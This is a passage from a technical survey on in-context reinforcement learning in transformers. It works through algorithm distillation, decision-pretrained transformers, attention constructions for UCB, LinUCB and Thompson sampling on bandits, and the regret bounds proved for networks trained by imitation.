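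the average of what the expert would do, over everything that is still possible given the history so far. In algorithm distillation the expert sees only that history, so the average changes nothing. In DPT the expert knows the problem, and the average over problems is the posterior over the best arm. In both cases the target does not depend on the logging algorithm, although Lin and colleagues note that a good one may reduce the number of samples that DPT needs.

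Approximate DPT is a variant for when the best arm of the training problems is unknown. The expert estimates that arm from the complete record and labels every earlier round with the estimate. The table applies the formula to the two-arm history.

| Source of the label | Policy the network learns | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1's next choice | UCB1 | 1 |
| A random player's next choice | random play | 0.50 |
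| The true best arm | Thompson sampling | 0.16 |
| The arm with the higher average, if the record ends here | greedy at this point | 0 |
| A draw from the final posterior over the best arm | Thompson sampling | 0.16 |

The row with the higher average shows the risk of using a best guess as the label. If the record stops after these 20 rounds, the label is always A, and the network learns to be certain of A when the evidence supports only 84% confidence. If the record continues, the label depends on which arms the logging algorithm plays next. If it samples both arms thoroughly, the final estimate will almost always be correct, and the target comes close to Thompson sampling. If it never returns to B, B's average stays at 0.50 and the label will almost always be A.

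Lin and colleagues therefore require that the distribution of the label, given the complete record, be close to the posterior over the best arm. In this example, always answering A gives a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\ln(1/0.84)\approx 0.17$ from that posterior, while drawing the label from the posterior gives zero. Such random labels lead to exact Thompson sampling, because the average of all possible later posteriors is the present one. But drawing them requires computing the posterior for the training records, which DPT was meant to avoid. In a navigation task, Lee and colleagues tried a substitute that takes less computation, using labels from policies that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm had learned on each training problem. The resulting network performed about as well as one trained on the true best actions.

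## How attention layers can compute UCB and Thompson sampling

Each training objective sets a target policy, but a network can match that policy only if some setting of its weights computes it. The most direct way to show that such weights exist is to construct them. This is fairly simple for the $K$-armed bandit, because UCB1 and Thompson sampling need only each arm's pull count and reward sum from the history. Linear bandits are harder because the network has to solve systems of linear equations.

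### Counting pulls with attention

In the two-arm example, each round's token is $(x_A, x_B, r)$, where $(x_A, x_B)$ encodes the arm and $r$ is the reward. A two-layer transformer can compute UCB1's choice from these tokens.

In the first layer, the feed-forward network attaches each reward to its arm by computing

$$c_a = \max(0,\; r + x_a - 1)$$

for both arms. This equals $r$ if the token records a pull of arm $a$. Otherwise it is 0, because rewards never exceed 1. A success on A becomes $(x_A, x_B, c_A, c_B) = (1,0,1,0)$, a failure on B becomes $(0,1,0,0)$, and the start token holds four zeros.

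The second layer begins with an attention head that gives every token the same score. Softmax turns equal scores into equal weights, so at the last of the 21 positions the head returns the average token:

$$\Big(\tfrac{16}{21},\tfrac{4}{21},\tfrac{12}{21},\tfrac{2}{21}\Big)\approx(0.762,\;0.190,\;0.571,\;0.095).$$

Softmax attention produces weighted averages rather than sums. This doesn't affect the estimated means, which are ratios, so $0.571/0.762$ is still 0.75. But UCB1's bonus depends on the pull count, which the network can recover only if it knows the length of the history. The position vector provides that length, so the network can compute B's four pulls as $21\times\frac{4}{21}$.

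The feed-forward network of the second layer then computes the UCB1 scores, 1.36 for A and 1.72 for B. This network is piecewise linear, so it can only approximate the division, logarithm and square root, but with enough units it can do so to any desired accuracy over a bounded range. The output layer divides the scores by a constant temperature $\tau$ and applies softmax. The network plays B 59% of the time at $\tau=1$, 97% at $\tau=0.1$ and 99.9% at $\tau=0.05$.

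Thompson sampling needs only a different function of the same counts. If the feed-forward network outputs $\ln 0.84\approx-0.17$ for A and $\ln 0.16\approx-1.83$ for B, softmax at $\tau=1$ returns the probabilities 0.84 and 0.16. Chen and colleagues prove that counts and reward sums are also enough for posterior sampling when the rewards are Gaussian with a known variance.

*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) proves a general version. If a learner's state depends on the history only through a sum with one term per round, as UCB's counts do, and the functions involved are smooth enough, then at most three softmax layers suffice for any number of rounds. The extra layer handles prompts in which an arm and its reward occupy separate tokens.

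The size of the network can depend on the horizon even when the number of layers is fixed, because an error of $\delta$ in the averaged token becomes an error of up to $T\delta$ in the count. If $\delta=0.001$, B's count is off by at most 0.02 pulls after 20 rounds but could be off by 20 pulls after 20,000, which would make the bonus of a rarely pulled arm meaningless. Wu and colleagues therefore fix the maximum horizon first and let the weights and the width of the feed-forward layers depend on it.

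### LinUCB by gradient descent

In a linear bandit, the history still reduces to two sums in LinUCB's formula, the matrix $V$ and the vector $\sum_s r_s x_{a_s}$. But LinUCB also needs $V^{-1}$, and a single feed-forward layer that inverts matrices could be enormous. Lin and colleagues spread the work over many layers, each carrying out one step of an iterative method.

Their network reads two tokens per round, one listing the feature vectors of the available arms and one recording the chosen vector and its reward. The arms may change from round to round. The estimate $\hat\theta$ that LinUCB uses is the one that minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty $\lambda\|\hat\theta\|^2$. Gradient descent approaches it from $\hat\theta=0$ by repeating

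$$\hat\theta \;\leftarrow\; \hat\theta - \frac{\eta}{2t-1}\Big[\sum_{s<t}\big(x_{a_s}^\top\hat\theta - r_s\big)\,x_{a_s} + \lambda\hat\theta\Big],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $2t-1$ is the number of tokens so far.

An attention head can compute this sum. In attention, the current token has a query vector, every earlier token has a key and a value, and the output is a sum of the values, with weights that depend on the products of the query and the keys. Let the current token hold the running estimate $\hat\theta$ and have the query $(\hat\theta, 1)$. Let the token for round $s$ have the key $(x_{a_s}, -r_s)$ and the value $-\eta\,x_{a_s}$. The product of query and key is then $x_{a_s}^\top\hat\theta - r_s$, the current estimate's error on round $s$, and summing the values weighted by these errors gives the gradient step. Another head adds the penalty term by attending only to the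 current token.

The two-arm example becomes a linear bandit if each arm gets its own coordinate. With $\lambda=1$ and $\eta=1/2$, the step size the construction prescribes here, the estimates should converge to $12/17\approx0.71$ for A and $2/5=0.40$ for B. After one layer they are 0.146 and 0.024. A's estimate comes within 1% of its final value after 20 layers, but B's takes 74 because its gradient sums over only four rounds.

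The same imbalance makes the depth grow with the horizon. A step size that is safe for a direction with hundreds of observations barely moves the estimate in a direction with none. The number of steps grows with the condition number, the ratio between the steepest and flattest curvature of the loss, which Lin and colleagues bound by a constant times $T$. This ratio tends to be large in bandit data because a successful learner concentrates its pulls on one arm. Plain gradient descent would therefore need a number of layers of order $T$. Accelerated gradient descent, which adds momentum from the previous step, needs a number of steps that grows only with the square root of the condition number. The construction implements it with one extra head and a small feed-forward network per layer, which reduces the depth to order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

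The bonus $\beta\sqrt{x_a^\top V^{-1}x_a}$ requires $V^{-1}x_a$ for every arm. Each of these vectors also minimises a quadratic function, so the same method finds it. The method uses four heads per arm in parallel, which gives the theorem's limit of $4K$ heads ($4A$ in the paper, which writes $A$ for the number of arms). A last pair of layers takes the inner product of each vector with $x_a$ and approximates the square root by a piecewise linear function. In the example, with $\beta=2$ as in the paper's experiments, the scores are 1.19 for arm A and 1.29 for arm B.

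Theorem 8 of Lin and colleagues states the accuracy of the result. For any $\varepsilon$ and $\tau$ that are small enough, there is a transformer with depth of order $\sqrt T$ and at most $4K$ heads such that

$$\big|\ln\pi_{\text{network}}(a\mid D_{t-1}) - \ln\pi_{\text{soft LinUCB}}(a\mid D_{t-1})\big| \le \varepsilon$$

for every round $t\le T$ and every arm $a$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, every probability is within about 5% of its target. The theorem assumes bounded noise, a bounded $\theta$, and feature vectors whose lengths lie between two positive constants.

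### ReLU attention and the softened choice

The construction uses different attention weights from a standard transformer. A gradient step weights each past round by a prediction error, which can be negative, whereas softmax weights are positive and add up to 1. Lin and colleagues therefore use ReLU attention, with weights of $\max(0, \text{query}\cdot\text{key})$ divided by the number of tokens. Two heads with opposite signs can then reproduce any error $e$, because $\max(0,e)-\max(0,-e)=e$. Lin and colleagues call the choice of ReLU technical and cite studies in which ReLU transformers perform about as well as softmax ones. Their own experiments also use ReLU attention, so neither the theorem nor the experiments directly cover softmax transformers.

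"Soft LinUCB" also differs from LinUCB, which always plays the arm with the highest score. Soft LinUCB plays arm $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}_a/\tau}$. A softmax output cannot match LinUCB in the sense of Theorem 8, because the losing arms would need probability zero and a log-probability of $-\infty$. LinUCB's choice is also discontinuous in the scores, so if two scores differ by 0.0001, an approximation error of 0.0002 can reverse it. Under soft LinUCB, an error of at most $\delta$ in each score changes each log-probability by at most $2\delta/\tau$.

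A lower temperature $\tau$ makes soft LinUCB follow LinUCB more closely, but it requires more accurate scores and therefore a larger network. In the example, soft LinUCB with $\tau=0.1$ plays B only 74% of the time. Lin and colleagues set $\tau$ near $1/\sqrt T$ for their regret bound.

### Thompson sampling through a matrix square root

For Thompson sampling, Lin and colleagues assume that $\theta$ has a Gaussian prior with variance $v$ in every direction and that the reward noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. With $\lambda=\sigma^2/v$, the posterior is Gaussian with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $\sigma^2V^{-1}$. Thompson sampling draws $\tilde\theta$ from this posterior, but the network is deterministic, so it has to output the probability that each arm has the highest expected reward under $\tilde\theta$.

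Writing the draw as $\tilde\theta = \hat\theta + \sigma V^{-1/2}z$, with $z$ a vector of independent standard normal variables, gives

$$x_a^\top\tilde\theta = m_a + u_a^\top z,\qquad m_a = x_a^\top\hat\theta,\quad u_a = \sigma V^{-1/2}x_a.$$

The numbers $m_a$ and the vectors $u_a$ therefore determine every winning probability. With two arms, A wins with probability $\Phi\big((m_A-m_B)/\|u_A-u_B\|\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

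The layers compute $\hat\theta$ by accelerated gradient descent, as before. For $u_a$ they need a matrix square root, which they get from a Padé approximation, meaning an approximation by a ratio of polynomials. For ordinary numbers the simplest one is

$$\sqrt{1+y}\approx 1+\frac{y/2}{1+y/4},$$

which gives 1.4 for $\sqrt2\approx1.414$. Adding a second fraction of the same kind gives 1.4138. When $y$ is a matrix, each division becomes a linear system, and accelerated gradient descent can solve it. The eigenvalues of $V$ spread further apart as the horizon grows, so the approximation needs more fractions and the network more heads, of order $KT^{1/4}$. The layers then solve one more linear system per arm to turn $V^{1/2}x_a$ into $V^{-1/2}x_a$. Depth remains of order $\sqrt T$.

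Theorem 10 requires stronger assumptions than the LinUCB theorem. Lin and colleagues assume, without proof, that a feed-forward network of some finite size can approximate the map from the $m_a$ and $u_a$ to the log-probabilities, and they do not bound that size for a given problem. They also assume that any two arms differ by at least a fixed distance. Without this assumption, $\|u_A-u_B\|$ in the two-arm formula could go to zero as the arms become identical, and $\Phi$ would turn into a step.

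The guarantee is also weaker. With high probability over the histories, the network's log-probability for any arm is at most $\varepsilon$ below that of Thompson sampling. The network may give some arms more probability than Thompson sampling does, so the construction can replace extremely small probabilities with a floor. The one-sided bound still implies a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most $\varepsilon$, so the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of arms differ by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$.

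### Compiling any regular learner

Lin and colleagues build a separate network for each algorithm, while Wu and colleagues (October 2026) give a single construction for a wide class of them. They describe an interactive learner by a state $s_t$, an update and a decision rule. The update computes $s_{t+1}$ from $s_t$, the last action and the feedback, and the decision rule turns the state into action probabilities. For UCB, the state contains the round number, the pull counts and the reward sums.

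Their Theorem 4.1 assumes a fixed horizon $T$ and a finite set of actions. The encodings of states, actions and feedback must be compact (in practice, fixed-length vectors with bounded entries). The initial state, the update and the decision scores must be Lipschitz, meaning that a change in the input changes the output by at most a constant multiple of its size, and a feed-forward network must be able to approximate them. The decision rule must be a softmax of finite scores, which may exclude illegal actions. Under these conditions, for every $\epsilon>0$ there is a causal transformer with depth at most of order $T$ whose action probabilities are within $\epsilon$ of the learner's in total variation on every legal history.

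The construction runs one round of the algorithm per layer. Each round has a workspace token, and every layer uses the same three heads to fetch the latest feedback, the latest action and the state from the previous round's workspace. A feed-forward network then computes the new state. After one layer, only the workspace of round 1 holds a correct state. After 21 layers, the workspace of round 21 holds the counts from the example, which are 12 successes in 16 pulls for one arm and 2 successes in 4 pulls for the other. A final layer converts these counts into probabilities.

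These heads work with ordinary softmax attention because they only look up tokens by their tags. Every token has a type tag and a round tag. A token that matches both tags gets the score $2C$ and every other token gets at most $C$, so with $N$ tokens, the share of attention on non-matching tokens is at most $(N-1)e^{-C}$. For 21 rounds the prompt has 83 tokens, and $C=10$ keeps this share below 0.4%.

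The small errors still pass from one state to the next. If the update has Lipschitz constant $L$, an error can grow by a factor of $L$ every round, so an algorithm with $L$ above 1 may require extreme precision over a long horizon. Errors in UCB's counts add up instead of multiplying, because each update only adds a new term to the old count.

Wu and colleagues also use the accuracy of single choices to bound the lost reward. If the network and the learner run side by side with the same randomness, the chance that they first pick different actions in any given round is at most $\epsilon$, so the chance that they ever diverge over $T$ rounds is at most $T\epsilon$. If the total return lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the expected loss is at most $R_{\max}T\epsilon$ ($BH\epsilon$ in the paper's notation). In a bandit with rewards up to 1, $R_{\max}$ is $T$, so the bound is $T^2\epsilon$. For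 this bound to guarantee an expected loss of at most one unit of reward over 500 rounds, $\epsilon$ must be at most $4\times10^{-6}$.

### Does UCB satisfy the conditions?

UCB1's state meets the conditions because the counts and sums are bounded over a fixed horizon, and adding one pull and one reward is a Lipschitz operation. UCB1's decision rule violates the conditions in two ways.

The bonus $\sqrt{2\ln t/N_a}$ is infinite for an arm with no pulls. Wu and colleagues avoid this by adding small positive constants, called pseudocounts, to the real counts, which changes the rule slightly. With one extra failed pull per arm, the scores in the example become 1.30 for A and 1.49 for B, and B's lead shrinks from 0.36 to about 0.19. One could also keep the original bonus and use the legality condition to force one pull of each arm at the start, as UCB1 does.

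The argmax fails the Lipschitz condition wherever two arms tie, for example after one success on each. Wu and colleagues suggest either replacing the argmax with a softmax, as Lin and colleagues do, or restricting the claim to histories in which the best score leads by a fixed margin. The theorem covers a softened UCB with pseudocounts on all histories, but UCB1 only away from ties. Thompson sampling needs a similar change, a small share of uniformly random play, because the logarithm of a winning probability has no lower bound. These conditions are sufficient for the proof, but a transformer might compute the exact rule without them.

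### How much depth the problem really needs

Wu and colleagues' construction needs on the order of $T$ layers because it passes the state along one round at a time. Attention can sum over all rounds at once, so the counting network needs only two layers. Lin and colleagues similarly construct a transformer that exactly matches a softened version of UCB-VI, an optimistic algorithm for problems in which actions change the state of the environment. It has $2h+8$ layers for episodes of $h$ steps, regardless of the number of episodes. A bandit with 0/1 rewards can be written as a two-step episode, in which the pull leads to a "success" or "failure" state and the next step gives the reward. Twelve layers would therefore suffice for a UCB-type rule at any horizon, although the width of the feed-forward layers grows with the square of the number of episodes.

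*Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer with a fixed depth of 12 layers can exactly implement a version of UCT, which applies the UCB rule at every branch of a search tree. The construction uses hard attention, which puts all weight on the highest-scoring token, and allows arbitrary functions in place of feed-forward layers. The length of its token vectors grows in proportion to the number of search steps. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) keeps the standard softmax, which earlier work had removed, in constructions for in-context reinforcement learning, but does not deal with bandits specifically.

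| Method | Rule | Attention | Layers | What else grows with the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | UCB, Thompson sampling | softmax | 2 or 3 | precision and width |
| Accelerated gradient descent | soft LinUCB | ReLU | order $\sqrt T$ | width |
| Gradient descent with Padé approximation | Thompson sampling, linear rewards | ReLU | order $\sqrt T$ | heads and width |
| One round per layer | any regular learner | softmax | order $T$ | width |
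| Tree search | UCT | hard | 12 | token length |

The $\sqrt T$ in the linear constructions comes from solving linear systems by iteration. LinUCB seems to fit the three-layer result, since $V$ and $\sum_s r_sx_{a_s}$ are sums over rounds and the remaining steps are continuous when $\lambda>0$. But a feed-forward network would have to approximate the matrix inversion in one pass, and Wu and colleagues bound only the number of layers, not their width. Lin and colleagues use more layers, which lets them state how wide each one must be.

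### Whether training finds these weights

All of these proofs construct the weights directly, and both Wu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues note that their theorems do not show that training finds such weights. Lin and colleagues construct a LinUCB network that works on every history within their theorem's bounds, regardless of how the training problems were distributed. The networks they trained in early experiments did not generalise well to shifted reward distributions, so they had probably learned something other than this construction.

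A network trained on an algorithm's recorded behaviour can still come close to reproducing it. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer to copy a UCB rule on 0/1 rewards, and it matched the rule's choices far better than a network with random weights did. Kim and colleagues trained networks that matched UCT's performance but not always its choice probabilities.

The networks in such experiments are also much smaller than the constructions. Lin and colleagues trained a transformer with 8 layers, 4 heads and token vectors of length 32 to imitate LinUCB over 200 rounds, with 10 arms and 5 features. For a problem of that size, their formula gives about 1,800 layers just to bring $\hat\theta$ within 0.1 of its exact value, and up to 40 heads per layer. The small network still came close to LinUCB's regret. They suggest that limited capacity explains the remaining gap, because a transformer trained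 on the easier task of copying UCB with five arms showed no gap.

The formula gives a depth that is sufficient for even the worst history within the bounds, such as one in which the learner pulled the same arm 200 times. The training loss counts only errors on histories that the logging algorithm produces, and a cruder approximation may be accurate enough for those.

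## Regret bounds for transformers trained by imitation

A network trained by imitation loses reward for two reasons. Its target policy, such as LinUCB or Thompson sampling, has regret of its own, and the network does not follow the target exactly. The regret of the network is therefore

$$\text{regret of the target} + \big(\text{reward of the target} - \text{reward of the network}\big).$$

Classical theory bounds the regret of the target algorithm, and Theorem 6 of Lin and colleagues bounds the difference in reward between the target and the trained transformer. The second bound depends on the number of training games, the size of the network, and how closely the logged histories resemble the target's own. Because rewards are averaged over the training prior, the two bounds add up to a bound on the transformer's Bayesian regret.

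### From likelihood to probabilities

Suppose first that training chooses among $N$ networks, one of which gives exactly the target's probabilities, and that it picks the one with the highest likelihood on the data. A wrong network can then win only by luck. How much luck it needs depends on the Hellinger distance between its probabilities $p$ and the target's probabilities $q$, defined by

$$D_H^2(p,q) = \sum_a\big(\sqrt{p(a)}-\sqrt{q(a)}\big)^2.$$

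After the 20-round history, Thompson sampling plays A with probability 0.84 and B with probability 0.16. If a network gives 0.80 and 0.20, the squared distance between the two distributions is 0.0027.

Let $p$ be the wrong network's label distribution and $q$ the target's. If the target draws a label $a$, the average of $\sqrt{p(a)/q(a)}$ is $\sum_a\sqrt{p(a)q(a)} = 1 - D_H^2/2$. Over $n$ independent labels, the product of these square roots has average $(1-D_H^2/2)^n$. The wrong network has the higher likelihood only if the product exceeds 1, and by Markov's inequality the probability of that is at most the average, which is below $e^{-nD_H^2/2}$. For the network with probabilities 0.80 and 0.20, about 3,400 labels bring this probability below 1%.

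Each of the wrong networks has such a chance to win. Adding up the chances shows that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the winner's average squared distance from the target is at most $2\ln(N/\delta)/n$. A game has $T$ rounds, and training maximises the likelihood of all rounds together, so Lin and colleagues prove an inequality of this kind for every round and add them. With $\hat\pi$ for the trained network and $\pi$ for the target, the result is

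$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{logged}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T D_H^2\big(\hat\pi(\cdot\mid D_{t-1}),\pi(\cdot\mid D_{t-1})\big)\Big] \le \frac{2T\ln(NT/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is now the number of training games.

A transformer's parameters can take infinitely many values, so Lin and colleagues replace $N$ with a covering number $\mathcal N$. This is the size of the smallest set of networks that includes, for every network in the class, one whose log-probabilities are within $1/(nT)^2$ of its own. For a transformer with $L$ layers, $M$ heads, token vectors of length $D$ and feed-forward layers of width $D'$, they show that $\ln\mathcal N$ is at most of order $L^2D(MD+D')$, up to logarithms. They also allow for a class that only approximates the target, which adds an error $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$ per round.

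### From logged histories to the network's own games

So far the guarantee covers only histories that the logging algorithm produced, but when the network plays, it produces its own. Lin and colleagues extend the guarantee in two steps, first from the logged histories to the target algorithm's histories, and then to the network's own.

Take a particular history and divide the probability that the target produces it by the probability that the logging algorithm produces it. The rewards cancel, which leaves a weight

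$$w = \prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid D_{t-1})}{f(a_t\mid D_{t-1})},$$

where $f$ is the logging algorithm. An average over the target's histories equals a weighted average over the logged ones, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates the weight from the error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[D_H] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{logged}}[w\,D_H] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{logged}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{logged}}[D_H^2]}.$$

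The quantity $\mathbb{E}_{\text{logged}}[w^2]$, which equals $\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[w]$, is the distribution ratio $\mathcal R$. It is 1 when the two policies are the same and larger otherwise. Summing over the rounds shows that the expected total distance on the target's histories is at most $T\sqrt{2\mathcal R\ln(NT/\delta)/n}$.

The step to the network's own games uses a relay. Let the target play the first $t$ rounds of a game and the network play the rest. With $t=T$ the target plays the whole game, and with $t=0$ the network does. Lowering $t$ by one changes the player in a single round, and the history before that round still comes from the target, so the bound on the distance applies. The two players choose different arms in that round with a probability of at most $D_H$, if their random choices are coupled as closely as possible. The proof then allows for the worst, a difference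 of $T$ in total reward. Adding up the $T$ changes gives

$$\big|\text{reward gap}\big| \le T^2\sqrt{\frac{2\mathcal R\ln(NT/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Theorem 6 is the general version. If rewards lie between $-1$ and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training data,

$$\big|\text{reward gap}\big| \le c\,T^2\sqrt{\mathcal R}\,\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\mathcal N T/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{real}}}\right)$$

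for a universal constant $c$. One factor of $T$ counts the rounds in which the network can depart from its target, and the other is the price of a departure. In a bandit that price is very pessimistic. A wrong pull costs at most 1 straight away, and the learner then carries on with one unusual observation in its history.

### The price of logging with another policy

In algorithm distillation, the logging algorithm is the target, so $\mathcal R = 1$. In DPT, the histories may come from any algorithm, and the ratio can be very large. Suppose the target is deterministic and the logging algorithm picks uniformly among five arms. In each round of a history produced by the target, the target gives its choice probability 1 and the logging algorithm gives it $1/5$. Over 200 rounds the ratio is $5^{200}$, or about $10^{140}$, and the bound would require that many times more training games.

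Now suppose the target plays half of the training games from start to finish. A history that the target produces with probability $p$ has probability at least $p/2$ in the mixed data, whatever happens in the other half. Every weight is therefore at most 2, so $\mathcal R\le2$. In general, a share $\alpha$ of target games gives $\mathcal R\le1/\alpha$. This yields the same guarantee as discarding the other games and training on the remaining $\alpha n$ with a ratio of 1.

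It matters that the target plays whole games. If a coin toss before each round decided whether the target or the random player moved, each of the target's choices would have probability $0.5+0.1=0.6$ in the data, and the ratio would be $(1/0.6)^{200}$, about $10^{44}$.

Varying the frequencies of random play has limited benefit. If the target plays the best of five arms 160 times and each of the others 10 times, any logging algorithm that draws arms independently at fixed frequencies produces that exact sequence with probability at most $0.8^{160}\times0.05^{40}$, which is below $10^{-67}$. Lee and colleagues used this kind of logging, with new frequencies for every problem, to generate the histories for their basic DPT. The ratio can also be infinite, as it is for Thompson sampling and the UCB1 logger, because the logger always opens with A and then B and Thompson sampling can open differently.

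For DPT, the target in the ratio is Thompson sampling, although the labels are the best arms. Keeping the ratio small therefore means including games played by Thompson sampling or something close to it. Lin and colleagues recommend this where feasible. They tested it on five-armed bandits with 0/1 rewards, using data in which Thompson sampling played 0, 10, 50 or 100% of the games. A larger ratio led to more regret, but even the network trained only on random games followed Thompson sampling for about the first 30 rounds, which they note is better than the theory predicts.

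### Regret of distilled LinUCB and of DPT

To get a regret bound from Theorem 6, Lin and colleagues need a target algorithm with low regret and a transformer that approximates it accurately enough. They construct a transformer that approximates soft LinUCB with error $\varepsilon_{\text{real}} = 1/T^3$. The approximation term $T^2\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{real}}}$ is then $\sqrt T$, which is no larger than LinUCB's own regret.

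Softening the choice also costs something. An arm whose score is $x$ below the top score has a probability of at most $e^{-x/\tau}$. With $\tau$ near $1/\sqrt T$, up to a logarithm, arms that score more than $1/(2\sqrt T)$ below the top have almost no probability. The choice then loses at most $1/\sqrt T$ in expected score per round, or $\sqrt T$ over the game. Soft LinUCB therefore keeps the classical rate. Theorem 9 states that if soft LinUCB both plays the training games and supplies the labels, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the Bayesian regret of the trained network is at most of order

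$$d\sqrt T\ln T + T^2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\mathcal N T/\delta)}{n}},\qquad \ln\mathcal N \lesssim T^{3.5}d^2K^3,$$

with logarithms dropped from the bound on $\ln\mathcal N$. For the second term to shrink to the level of the first, $n$ must grow like $T^{6.5}$. Doubling the length of the game then takes about 90 times as many training games.

Theorem 11 is the counterpart for DPT, with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise. The order of the bound is

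$$d\sqrt T\ln(Td) + \sqrt{\mathcal R}\,T^2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\mathcal N T/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\mathcal R$ compares Thompson sampling with the logging algorithm. The first term comes from Russo and Van Roy's argument for Thompson sampling. The distribution ratio enters twice, because the network's error now has to be $1/(\mathcal RT^3)$. The size of the network also depends on the feed-forward width that the Thompson sampling construction leaves open. Lin and colleagues' proof deals with the unbounded Gaussian noise in the likelihood step. It does not deal with it in the reward step, where Theorem 6 needs bounded rewards. Truncating the rewards would probably repair this at the cost of some extra factors.

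For approximate DPT, the bracket in Theorem 6 gains the term $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the average divergence of the labels from the posterior over the best arm. The bound is useful only when this divergence is very small. Over 200 rounds, $T^2\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}}$ exceeds 200 unless the divergence is below $2.5\times10^{-5}$. In the two-arm example, always answering A gave a divergence of 0.17.

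### Bounds that assume an exact fit

Lee and colleagues avoid the training-error term altogether by assuming an exact fit. Any bound on posterior sampling then applies to the network.

Their Corollary 6.2 bounds the expected regret after $E$ episodes of $H$ steps, in problems with $S$ states and $K$ actions, by order $\mathcal C H^{3/2}S\sqrt{KE}$, up to logarithmic factors. A bandit has $H=S=1$ and one round per episode, so the bound after $T$ rounds is of order $\mathcal C\sqrt{KT}$, again up to logarithmic factors. The coverage constant $\mathcal C$ is the largest ratio of a problem's probability under the test distribution to its probability under the training distribution, much like the constant $c$ in Russo and Van Roy's result on wrong priors.

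The proof takes one line, since the average regret over the test distribution is at most $\mathcal C$ times the average over the training distribution. This holds for any policy, and the two sides can be equal. In the earlier example, the policy that never pulled arm 2 had an average regret of 0.2, and the rare problem made up one case in 1,000. Testing only on the rare problem gives $\mathcal C = 1000$ and a bound of 200, which is exactly that policy's regret there. If the test set contains a problem that the training prior rules out, $\mathcal C$ is infinite. This was the case in one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, but the network, trained only on Gaussian rewards, still did well on 0/1 rewards.

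Corollary 6.3 covers the DPT trained on linear bandit histories from a Thompson sampler that ignored the arms' features. If the test problems come from the training prior, the DPT's regret is at most of order $d\sqrt T$, while the bound for the sampler is of order $\sqrt{KT}$. The DPT's bound is much smaller when there are many arms and few features. In the accompanying experiment, with 10 arms, two features and 200 rounds, the two expressions are closer, at about 28 and 45.

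An exact fit removes the distribution ratio from the bound, leaving only the condition that the logging algorithm can produce every history that could arise when the network plays. Gaussian Thompson sampling satisfies this condition because it gives every arm a positive probability in every round. With any realistic number of training games, however, a history that occurs once in $10^{100}$ games will almost certainly be missing from the data, so the network's response to it depends only on the fit to other histories.

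### The bounds against the experiments

The transformer that came close to LinUCB's regret in Lin and colleagues' experiment learned from 100,000 games, with $T=200$, $d=5$ and $K=10$. In Theorem 9, ignoring constants and logarithms, these values give

$$\ln\mathcal N \approx 200^{3.5}\times5^2\times10^3 \approx 2.8\times10^{12}.$$

With 100,000 games, the training-error term is $200^2\sqrt{2.8\times10^{12}/10^5}$, or about 200 million. If mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret over 200 rounds can't exceed 200, even for a learner that always plays the worst arm. The term falls below 200 only with about $10^{17}$ training games, a trillion times as many as in the experiment, and matching the classical term $d\sqrt T\approx71$ takes about $10^{18}$.

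Part of this comes from rounding in the theorem. Substituting the construction's depth, number of heads and width directly into the covering bound gives $\ln\mathcal N\approx3\times10^{10}$ and about $10^{15}$ games. Nearly all of that comes from the width of one feed-forward layer, which approximates the square root in the exploration bonus and needs more than three million units to reach an error of $1/T^3$.

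The 8-layer network in the experiment was far smaller. If its feed-forward layers had the usual width for this architecture, four times the token length, the same formula gives $\ln\mathcal N\approx5\times10^5$. The error term then falls below 200 with about $2\times10^{10}$ games. This figure assumes that a network this small can reproduce LinUCB, which no theorem shows.

### How much of the horizon dependence is real

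*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this kind of pretraining as behaviour cloning, or learning to predict an expert's actions from recordings. For a long time, theory suggested that behaviour cloning scales badly with task length, because one early mistake takes the learner into situations the expert never recorded. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the logarithmic loss, which algorithm distillation also uses, removes much of this penalty. Their setting covers algorithm distillation if we treat the whole history as the current state.

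Comparing complete games rather than single rounds removes the factor $T$ that came from adding up the rounds. In algorithm distillation, the product of the network's probabilities over all rounds is the likelihood of the recorded game, apart from the reward probabilities, which cancel when two networks are compared. The earlier Markov argument therefore applies with each game as one observation. For $N$ candidate networks that include the target, it bounds the squared Hellinger distance between the learned and target distributions over whole games by $2\ell/n$, where $\ell=\ln(N/\delta)$. Since a game's total reward is at most $T$, the reward gap is at most $T\sqrt{2\ell/n}$.

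A deterministic expert allows a further improvement. Let $u$ be the probability that the network gives to all of the expert's choices in a game. Then

$$1-\mathbb{E}[u] \le 2\big(1-\mathbb{E}[\sqrt u]\big) = D_H^2 \le \frac{2\ell}{n},$$

because $1-u=(1-\sqrt u)(1+\sqrt u)$. The left side is the probability that the network ever departs from the expert, so the reward gap is at most $2T\ell/n$. It now shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ rather than $1/\sqrt n$. The table compares the number of games that each argument needs to bring the gap down to one unit of reward when $T=200$.

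| Argument | Bound on the reward gap | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| Round by round, as in Theorem 6 with $\mathcal R=1$ | $T^2\sqrt{2\ell/n}$ | $3.2\times10^9\,\ell$ |
| Whole games, randomized expert | $T\sqrt{2\ell/n}$ | $80{,}000\,\ell$ |
| Whole games, deterministic expert | $2T\ell/n$ | $400\,\ell$ |

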